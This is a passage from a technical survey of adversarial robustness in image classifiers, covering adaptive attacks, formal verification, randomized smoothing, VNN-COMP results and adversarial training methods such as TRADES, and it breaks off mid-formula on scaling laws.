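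Expectation over transformation (EoT) is for randomised models. The attack computes the gradient many times, with a new random draw each time, and follows the average. Croce and Hein used 20 gradients per step for randomised defences. Pintor and colleagues used 2,000 random points around the image for the discontinuous network, so each step takes about 2,000 times as much computation.

A detector requires a different change, because the attack's loss must then include two aims, fooling the classifier and not triggering the detector. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences they studied, and concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand.

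*Keep It Real* also tested compression methods that reconstruct more realistic images, and these lost only a little accuracy under adaptive attacks. Attacks with the true gradients were the strongest or close to it, as expected without gradient masking. At the larger limit of 16/255, however, attacks with the U-Net approximation were sometimes stronger, so the evidence against gradient masking is weaker there.

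### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

The same mistakes still occur with newer defences. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model to remove both the noise and any adversarial change. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review, describes a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues that found two faults in earlier tests of this defence. The tests had computed the gradients through the generative model incorrectly and had purified each image only once, although the result is random. After Kassis and colleagues corrected both faults, the defence's robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote over several purifications.

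*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports a similar problem with defences against attackers who reconstruct a model's private training images. Researchers had tested these defences with fixed attacks and settings, and simple changes to the attack recovered substantially more.

Adversarial training can also produce gradient masking by accident. The best-known case is catastrophic overfitting, which affects training on single-step attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li and colleagues (2024) found another case in TRADES, a widely used training method that relies on multi-step attacks. According to Talluri, this masking depends on settings such as the batch size and learning rate.

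In the unstable training runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD changed only slightly from one epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next. But within a single epoch, two measures computed from the attack's gradients changed sharply, and the loss around the images became jagged. A developer who monitors only PGD accuracy could pick a version of the model that looks robust because its gradients have just become useless to the attack. Running AutoAttack on the chosen version before publishing the result takes little compute and helps guard against this mistake.

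## How far repeated attacks can stand in for proof

The checks in the previous section can expose a weak attack, but passing all of them shows only that several good attacks failed on an image. The stronger claim that no permitted change to that image makes the model wrong needs a proof. Extending this claim to untested images also requires an assumption about where those images come from.

### Why more attempts do not add up to a proof

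If an image has an adversarial example and each random restart of PGD has a 1% chance of finding one, the chance that 100 independent restarts all miss is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It falls to about 5% after 300 restarts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the chance that a restart finds an adversarial example. If the chance is one in 10,000, then 1,000 restarts all miss about 90% of the time. If the model's gradients are useless, the chance may be zero, and no number of restarts helps. By the 3/n rule for zero counts, 1,000 failures suggest that the chance is below 0.3%. But even a 0.2% chance means that an adversarial example exists.

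*SoundnessBench* (2024) provides small networks that contain planted counterexamples and are trained so that PGD does not find them. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that try to prove properties of neural networks, included 60 problems of this kind in 2026. A simple entrant that searched with PGD found no counterexamples in them, while the overall winner found 45, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. This result shows that PGD can miss counterexamples that exist, but not how often it does so in ordinary networks, since developers do not normally train networks to hide errors from PGD.

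### Proof by bounds

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. For a classifier, it calculates a lower bound on the margin (the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class) over all permitted inputs. If that bound is positive, the model is locally robust at the example.

Consider a tiny model with one input x, which the attacker may set anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two hidden neurons of the common ReLU type, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

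h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), margin = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The margin equals 1.5 − |x|, so its true minimum is 0.5 and the model is robust.

The simplest method tracks each neuron's range separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove robustness, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 at once, which no input can cause.

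Linear bounds account for how the neurons depend on the input. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and h₂ never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These two limits add to 1 for every x, so the margin is at least 0.5, which proves robustness. CROWN, a widely used method, carries such linear bounds through every layer of a network, and a variant called α-CROWN adjusts their slopes to tighten the result.

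A positive bound proves that the model is robust, but in deep networks the slack from each layer accumulates, and the final bound is often negative even for a robust model. Verification by bounds alone is therefore incomplete, because a negative bound doesn't show whether the model is robust.

### Complete verification

A complete method always reaches an answer given enough time. Branch and bound does this by splitting the problem into cases whenever the bound is inconclusive. In the tiny model, the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 are enough. In each case, one neuron is zero and the other is at most 1, so even the simple ranges give a margin of at least 0.5.

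Each ReLU neuron whose input can be either positive or negative may need its own split, so 50 such neurons give up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) cases. The method is usable only because good bounds rule out large groups of cases at once.

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) describes the same choices as equations and inequalities for a general-purpose solver. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output h must satisfy

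h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. The solver can then minimise the margin, or it can serve as an exact minimum-norm attack by finding the smallest change that causes an error.

Finding the exact answer takes a lot of computation. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), Marro and Lombardi ran a MIP solver on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, or a little over one core-hour for each combination of image and network, although this total includes test runs and some ordinary attacks.

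Branch and bound can handle larger networks when it computes bounds quickly on a graphics card, but a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. At VNN-COMP 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, in a benchmark whose permitted changes range from a single pixel to the whole image. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it proved only 123 of 200 properties, although changes were limited to 1/255.

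### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from the original model. To classify an image x, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the original model on many noisy copies, and returns the class predicted most often. A small change to x shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so each class's share of the predictions can change by only a limited amount.

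Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turned this into a guarantee in 2019. If the winning class's true share of the votes is at least p, with p above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

The evaluator has to estimate p from samples. If all n noisy copies receive the same answer, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. The table shows the resulting radius for σ = 0.25.

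| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

More samples strengthen this guarantee, unlike more failed restarts, because the theorem lets us use the average answer under noise to draw a conclusion about every small change. The guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each image, and it covers only the smoothed classifier. It also suits ℓ2 limits better than ℓ∞ limits. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74, far larger than any radius in the table. A larger σ extends the radius, but the model has to recognise noisier images.

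The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Guarantee | Cost per example | Feasible model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | A success disproves robustness, but a failure proves nothing | Up to about 9,770 passes for AutoAttack | Any model that the evaluator can run |
| Bounds alone | Proof or no answer | About two forward passes for simple ranges, more for linear bounds | 0.1 to 1.5 million parameters on one VNN-COMP benchmark |
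| Branch and bound | Proof or counterexample, unless time runs out | Seconds to more than 1,000 seconds | A few million parameters, occasionally over 100 million |
| MIP | Exact smallest change, unless time runs out | Roughly one core-hour in Marro and Lombardi's experiment | About 2,000 to 80,000 parameters in the same experiment |
| Randomized smoothing | Proof for the smoothed classifier, with a small chance of error | Thousands of forward passes | Any model that the evaluator can run |

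### Why verifiers attack first

An image that has an adversarial example can't be proved robust, and an attack can often find such an example quickly. Many verifiers therefore attack first and attempt a proof only if the attack fails. SuperSimple, the PGD-based entrant mentioned above, runs PGD, then tries CROWN and then α-CROWN if PGD finds nothing, and answers "unknown" if those fail too. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered it as a baseline. α,β-CROWN adds branch and bound, and MIP for smaller networks.

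The table shows both tools' results in the main part of the competition. The "image classifiers" row combines four benchmarks based on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, MNIST and a set of house numbers.

| Problems | Total | Counterexamples: SuperSimple | Counterexamples: α,β-CROWN | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole regular track | 3,373 | 1,007 | 1,182 | 544 | 1,982 |
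| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| Image classifiers | 640 | 205 | 209 | 21 | 318 |
| Logic puzzles written as networks | 100 | 34 | 50 | 31 | 50 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 0 | 45 | 11 | 14 |

On the image classifiers, SuperSimple found 98% as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 7% as many proofs. The proof figure makes bounds look weaker than they are, because the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out images that basic CROWN can prove. Even so, most of α,β-CROWN's advantage on ordinary classifiers came from proving robustness where attacks had failed, rather than from finding more errors. It left 113 of the 640 problems unresolved, and some of those may have adversarial examples that both tools missed.

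The vision transformers provide similar evidence about a longer attack. The α,β-CROWN team had removed most images on which PGD, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found an adversarial example. On the 200 images in the benchmark, α,β-CROWN found no counterexamples and proved 123 robust. PGD had therefore missed nothing on those 123, but the other 77 remained undecided.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer images and received full marks because no competitor produced a counterexample. That may be a real advance, but ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network once, but they have no equally quick check for a claimed proof. They find an error only if another tool produces a valid counterexample or the right answer is known in advance. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term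 goal of having tools produce proofs that a separate program could check.

Rounding is another weak point, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but the network runs with rounded numbers. Its answer for an input very close to the class boundary may therefore depend on the software that runs the model.

### Bracketing the true robust accuracy

If an evaluator both attacks and tries to prove every test image, each image ends up broken, proved or undecided. The share of proved images is the certified accuracy, and the share of proved and undecided images together is the accuracy under attack. On that test set,

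certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

For the competition, Kaulen trained networks with a method that makes proofs easier and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for up to 1,000 seconds each. The table shows four of these networks, all for CIFAR-10. The upper bound adds the share of images that timed out to the certified accuracy, assuming every other image was already misclassified or had a counterexample. The gap between the two bounds is therefore the share of undecided images.

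| ℓ∞ limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

For the first network, the true robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy but a higher upper bound, so these results do not determine which network is more robust at 2/255. Certified accuracy alone would have favoured the first network, perhaps only because the verifier handles it better. Narrowing the ranges takes a lot of time. Across all six networks that Kaulen trained, the verifier timed out on 2,994 images, which amounts to almost 35 days of computing on one machine running them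 in turn.

A model whose robustness can be proved may still be less robust than one tested only with attacks. The best CIFAR-10 models tested by Scionis and colleagues scored 67.8% under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 8/255, which is higher than even the clean accuracy of the networks in the table at that limit. For such a model to be less robust than the CNN-7 network, AutoAttack would have to miss adversarial examples for at least about 31% of all test images, which is very unlikely for an ordinary adversarially trained network. A developer who chooses the provable network gains certainty about particular images but probably gives up a lot of actual robustness.

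### How hard the problems are in theory

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed "yes" answer. Deciding whether an image has an adversarial example is such a problem, because running the model once is enough to check a proposed example. Marro and Lombardi proved that this problem is also NP-hard for ReLU classifiers, meaning that every other problem in NP can be translated into it.

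Their proof uses the fact that ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. Let inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false. "NOT x" is then 1 − x, and "a OR b OR c" is

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)).

To check whether all m such clauses are true, the network sums their values, subtracts m − 1 and applies another ReLU, which outputs 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. If the network changes its answer only when this output is 1, finding an adversarial example means finding values that make the whole formula true, which is a standard NP-hard problem. The logic puzzles in the VNN-COMP table are networks of this kind, with extra neurons to reject inputs other than 0 and 1. PGD found 34 of the 50 existing solutions.

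Proving that no adversarial example exists is the complementary problem, and no known kind of certificate for it is always short and easy to check. Training a robust network is harder still in the worst case. An attacker looks for a change that causes an error, while the developer must find weights for which no change does, which puts a search over all changes inside a search over all weights. Marro and Lombardi proved that this is Σ2P-hard, even for a single example. Σ2P contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem instantly, and a standard conjecture implies that its hardest problems are harder than any in NP.

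These results concern the worst case. A network whose weights are all zero gives every input the same answer, so it is trivially robust. The training result therefore depends on restricting which weights are allowed, and such a restriction can itself be hard to satisfy. Marro and Lombardi suggest that the difference in difficulty helps explain why attacks keep breaking published defences. It may contribute, but many of the defences in the previous section failed for the simpler reason that their developers had tested them with faulty or badly chosen attacks.

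### Comparing attacks with exact distances

Marro and Lombardi also propose Counter-Attack, a defence that avoids the harder training problem by checking each input when the model is in use. It runs an attack on every incoming input and flags the input if a change within ε alters the model's answer. Suppose an attacker changes the answer by moving an image x to x′, within ε of x. The original x is then within ε of x′ and has a different answer, so an exact attack on x′ will find a change that alters the answer, and Counter-Attack will flag x′. An attacker with a limit larger than ε can evade the check, but finding an input that does so is Σ2P-hard in the worst case.

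An exact attack is too slow for everyday use, so the researchers tested whether ordinary attacks come close enough. They used about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with nine small networks per dataset. For each image and network, they took the smallest ℓ∞ change found by any of six attacks or random noise and compared it with the exact minimum from the MIP solver.

| Dataset | Average excess, slow settings | Average excess, fast settings | R², slow settings | R², fast settings |
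|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.09% | 4.65% | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.21% | 2.04% | 0.997 | 0.998 |

R² measures how well a straight line predicts the exact distance from the attack's distance, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fast settings did about as well as the slow ones and took about eight hours on an ordinary desktop computer. A combination of three attacks reached an R² of at least 0.986 in three of the four cases and 0.935 in the other.

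Errors of this size would hardly affect a robustness score. If every distance were 2.21% too large, the accuracy measured at 8/255 would be the true accuracy at about 7.83/255. The experiment is therefore good evidence that combined attacks can accurately measure the robustness of small networks, whether trained conventionally or adversarially.

The case for using repeated attacks as certificates is weaker. Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting the attack's distances with the straight line, but a corrected distance is only an estimate and may be too large for a particular image. They also excluded the images for which the solver could not establish the exact minimum, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, and those images may be harder for attacks too. Even if the correlation is high on average, an attacker who knows which attacks Counter-Attack runs can look for inputs on which they fail.

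Within a certification procedure, ordinary attacks can therefore reject examples but not certify them.

### From tested examples to unseen ones

Proofs for the test images don't directly cover other images. One way to predict the robustness of other images is to study how robustness varies from image to image. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured each image's critical ε, the largest perturbation limit at which a complete verifier can prove that the answer stays correct.

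One way to find the smallest perturbation that fools a model is to check several size limits in parallel. A proof that no attack succeeds within one limit makes it unnecessary to check smaller limits, and a successful attack makes it unnecessary to check larger ones. Each result therefore narrows the range and frees computing time for new limits in between.

For 11 of 12 fully connected MNIST networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The values for training and test images did not differ significantly for any of the 12 networks, which suggests that robustness measured on one set of digits carries over to new digits from the same source. If the log-normal shape were reliable, an evaluator could use a modest sample to estimate the share of new images that would withstand attack at any given limit.

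The distribution's shape is not reliable enough for that in general. Most of the adversarially trained networks that Bosman and colleagues examined did not follow it, and robust accuracy matters most for these networks. Failure to reject a distribution in a statistical test is also weak evidence about its extremes, where the least robust images lie. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, complete verification required too much computation to produce dependable distributions.

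Izza and Marques-Silva (2025), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, object that checks around selected inputs are always inconclusive about the model as a whole. One of their examples is a classifier that takes a single number as input and correctly classifies all five of its training points. Its answer changes at about 0.6946, so 0.69 and 0.70 get different answers, but proofs of robustness around the training points at 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 1 would not reveal this. Izza and Marques-Silva show that every classifier with continuous inputs and at least two possible answers has inputs where a change within the allowed limit alters the answer, however small that limit is, so none can be robust everywhere.

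This rules out robustness at every conceivable input, but few applications need that. Points on the boundary between "ship" and "deer" may be images that show neither, so no answer is correct for them. If new inputs come from the same source as the test set, a random sample estimates how often the model is robust on them, to within sampling error.

The objection is stronger when the inputs change. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that assuming a fixed source of inputs ignores such drift. The drop that Xie and colleagues found on web pictures shows how large the effect can be, and proving every ImageNet result would not have predicted it. Checking each incoming input, as in Counter-Attack, does not depend on the test set, but it requires an attack or a proof attempt for every prediction.

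## Adversarial training step by step

Unlike Counter-Attack, adversarial training runs all its attacks before the model is in use, so the finished model needs only one forward pass per input. The method proves nothing about any particular input, but Xie and colleagues compared attacks on 29 leading models, and all of them were adversarially trained.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each example with the highest loss that a permitted change can cause:

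minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is an evasion attack on one example, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the example the attack returns. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about them in 1939 and 1945.

If the inner maximum is small enough, the model is locally robust at that example. With cross-entropy loss, a maximum below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) is sufficient, because the correct class then has a probability above one half at every permitted input. But the developer sees only the loss that the attack reached, and the true maximum may be higher. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove local robustness, and neither does a failed attack on a test image.

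### One training step

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of training examples, for instance 128 images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with a few steps of PGD from a random starting point, keeping the current weights fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
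5. Discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) involves five million attacks. Restarting each attack from several points would make it stronger, but Mądry and colleagues see no benefit in this during training because the next epoch attacks the same image from a new random point.

The attacked images soon go out of date as training changes the model. The linear model in the first section has weights (2, −1, 0.5), and with ε = 0.2 the worst change for class +1 is (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2), which lowers the margin by 0.7. If training changes the second weight from −1 to +1, the old change lowers the margin by only 0.3, but the new worst change, (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2), still lowers it by 0.7. A developer who kept the old examples would see the loss on them fall even though the model was as easy to attack as before.

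### Why an approximate attack still gives a useful update

Step 3 treats the attacked image as a fixed input, although the worst change to the image depends on the model's weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions. It implies that the gradient computed with the worst input held fixed gives a direction that lowers the maximum loss.

The linear model shows why. Its signed margin after the worst change is

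y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁,

and the gradient of this with respect to w is yx − ε · sign(w). The worst change is δ = −yε · sign(w). If the developer simply inserts the attacked input x + δ and differentiates the ordinary margin, the result is y(x + δ), which is also yx − ε · sign(w).

If the attack achieves only half the possible change, the gradient is yx − (ε/2) · sign(w), which is the exact gradient for a limit of ε/2. The weak attack still moves the weights in a useful direction, but the developer is in effect training for half the intended limit.

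Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their ReLU neurons make the loss non-smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on experiments, in which the loss on freshly attacked training images fell steadily during training. This is good evidence that the updates work against PGD, but the loss would also fall if the network learned to hinder PGD's search without becoming robust. The trained model therefore still needs testing with other attacks.

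### The recipe of Mądry and colleagues

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a residual network with layers ten times the usual width, random crops and flips of the images, and the seven-step attack described earlier. Trained without adversarial examples, the same network classified 95.2% of the test set correctly. Adversarial training reduced this to 87.3%, but the network still classified 45.8% correctly under their strongest PGD attack.

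On MNIST, a small convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 99.2% without adversarial training, and a single FGSM step reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. After adversarial training with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 and a perturbation limit of 0.3, the network had a clean accuracy of 98.8%. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 starting points.

### TRADES

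The best-known variant, TRADES, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Boundary error is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly but would misclassify after some permitted change. In the worked example with five inputs and ε = 0.2, clean error is 20%, boundary error is 40% and robust error is 60%.

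TRADES has a separate term for each part. It minimises the average over the training examples of

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) ),

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for x. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ.) KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the form in which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) states the second term:

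KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) ) = Σₖ pₖ(x′) · log( pₖ(x′) / pₖ(x) ).

It is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards answers that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct.

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 on the clean image and 0.4 on the attacked one. The first term, the loss on the clean image, is −log 0.7 = 0.36, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.19. The total is 0.55 with β = 1, mostly from the first term, and rises to 1.51 with β = 6, mostly from the divergence.

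The attack in TRADES maximises the divergence instead of the usual loss. It cannot start at x, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there and so has zero gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise to x before the first PGD step. The second term needs no label, so a developer can apply it to unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and tested each CIFAR-10 model with 20 steps of PGD:

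| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 1 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2. On MNIST, over the same range of weights, robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%, while clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point.

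The right weight β depends on how many inputs an attacker is likely to change. On a larger network, β = 1 gave a clean accuracy of 88.64% and a robust accuracy of 49.14%, while β = 6 gave 84.92% and 56.61%. If all errors are equally harmful and the attacker does as well as PGD, the higher weight gives more correct answers only when the attacker changes more than a third of the inputs. If errors caused by an attacker do more harm than ordinary ones, the higher weight becomes the better choice at a smaller share of changed inputs.

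### Choosing the settings

The table compares three CIFAR-10 recipes. The most recent is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

| | Mądry and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Bartoldson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy on attacked images | TRADES, β = 1 or 6 | TRADES, β = 5 |
| PGD steps | 7 of 2/255 | 10 of about 1.8/255 | 10 of 2/255 |
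| Limit | 8/255 | About 7.9/255 | 8/255 |
| Network | ResNet, ten times wider | WideResNet-34-10 | WideResNet-94-16 for the best model |
| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 500 million samples for the best model, seven in eight synthetic |

The attack used in adversarial training has hardly changed in seven years. In each recipe, the combined length of the steps exceeds the limit on the perturbation. Training uses only seven or ten steps, far fewer than a thorough test needs, because the attack has to run millions of times.

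The training limit should be at least as large as the limit at which the model has to be robust. When Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at other ℓ∞ limits, accuracy at smaller limits was at least as high as at the training limit. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training limit.

Robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification. The network has to put every permitted altered version of each training image on the correct side of its class boundary, as well as the original, and this takes a more intricate boundary. Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks, starting with one that had only two filters in its first layer and doubling the size each time. The smallest networks learned the digits normally from clean images, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label.

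More training data also helps. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, added 500,000 small images from the web to CIFAR-10 and labeled them with an ordinary classifier. The best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. On the 2021 leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, the top two models used extra data. The third model's only extra data was a million synthetic images, and it scored two points lower than the first.

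Developers now generate most of their training images with diffusion models, which learn to produce new images resembling a given collection. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on generated images, and it still reached 71.7% accuracy on the real test set under AutoAttack.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving or at least don't get worse when training continues after they fit the training set perfectly, but adversarially trained ones often get much worse. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, in which the loss on attacked training images continues to fall while the loss on attacked test images rises.

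In their main CIFAR-10 run, the size of the weight updates dropped tenfold after 100 epochs and again after 150. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then declined for the rest of training and ended at 48.6%. They found the same pattern on other datasets:

| Dataset | Norm and limit | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
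| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust overfitting is separate from the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training. It also occurs with multi-step PGD and TRADES, and develops over many epochs.

Rice and colleagues found that none of the usual remedies, used alone, beat stopping early. Gentler schedules for the update size smoothed the curve but lowered its peak. On a ResNet-18, early stopping gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%. Training to the end gave 51.2% with cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, and 50.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Larger networks reached a higher peak, but their robust accuracy also declined afterwards. Rice and colleagues conclude that neither classical statistics nor the modern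 theory of large networks fully explains this decline.

#### Choosing a checkpoint

The last version of the model is rarely the most robust, so the developer has to save versions (checkpoints) during training and attack each of them. The images for this test must be in neither the training set nor the test set. Robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, so it doesn't show when robustness on new images starts to fall. Using the test set to choose the checkpoint makes the published score slightly too high.

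Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images for this purpose. The checkpoint that did best on them under PGD had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, only 0.2 points below the best checkpoint of the run. Because every checkpoint is tested on the same images, the decline is visible even in a sample this small.

Running a ten-step PGD attack on 1,000 images after each epoch takes about 21,000 model passes, roughly 2% of what the epoch's training takes. AutoAttack on the same images would take about five million passes for a model with 50% robust accuracy, several times as many as the training epoch. It therefore makes sense to choose the checkpoint with PGD and run AutoAttack only once, on the chosen checkpoint.

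Robust overfitting also distorted comparisons between training methods. TRADES had looked clearly better than plain PGD training, partly because its published robust accuracy of 56.6% came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped early and tested with the same 20-step attack, reached 57.7%. TRADES is still widely used, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained all their models with it.

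### Lower clean accuracy and other norms

The loss of clean accuracy matters because most inputs in most applications come from ordinary users. The two CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues have clean accuracies of 95.2% for the ordinary network and 87.3% for the robust one. If the ordinary network fails on every attacked image and the robust one classifies 45.8% of them correctly, the robust network gives more correct answers overall only when the attacker changes more than about 15% of the inputs.

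Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which no training method could avoid the loss. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into strips of width ε, and the correct class alternates from strip to strip. A classifier that follows the strips is always right on clean inputs, but every input lies within ε of a strip with the other class, so its robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both measures.

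This example works because the permitted changes can change an input's true class. Researchers choose the usual limits on image changes to prevent this, so on photographs much of the lost accuracy probably comes from too little data and too small a network. Over the past few years, the most robust CIFAR-10 models have also become more accurate on clean images, which supports this explanation.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, as the rankings across norms suggested. But Mądry and colleagues report that their MNIST network, trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, remained quite accurate under ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5, which were big enough to confuse people too. They tested this only with PGD, which is often not the strongest attack on MNIST models, so the network may be less robust to ℓ2 changes than these results suggest. If an attacker might use several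 kinds of change, the developer should train and test on all of them.

### Results since 2017

The table shows how CIFAR-10 results have developed under AutoAttack at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ResNet of Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16, extra data | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16, extra data | 92.23% | 66.58% (66.56% with a further attack) |
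| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16, synthetic data | | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet | | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16, mostly synthetic data | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by more than 22 points in the first four years and by about 7 in the next three. Most of the increase coincided with larger networks and more training images. Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model still fails on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, whereas the best ordinary classifiers now get almost every unchanged CIFAR-10 image right.

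ImageNet models have improved too. At their best checkpoint, the public models that Rice and colleagues studied in 2020 scored 37.3% under PGD at 4/255. The strongest of the ten models that Scionis and colleagues tested in 2026 scored 53.9% at the same limit. The real improvement is probably larger, because the later figure comes from AutoAttack, which is usually a stronger attack than PGD.

### Scaling and its limits

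Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether still larger networks and datasets could close the CIFAR-10 gap. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images from seven sources. The sources differed in quality, which the researchers measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images. An FID of zero would mean that the two are indistinguishable by this measure. With few exceptions, the networks trained on each image only once.

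The researchers then fitted formulas to the test loss. For perfect synthetic data, their main formula is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

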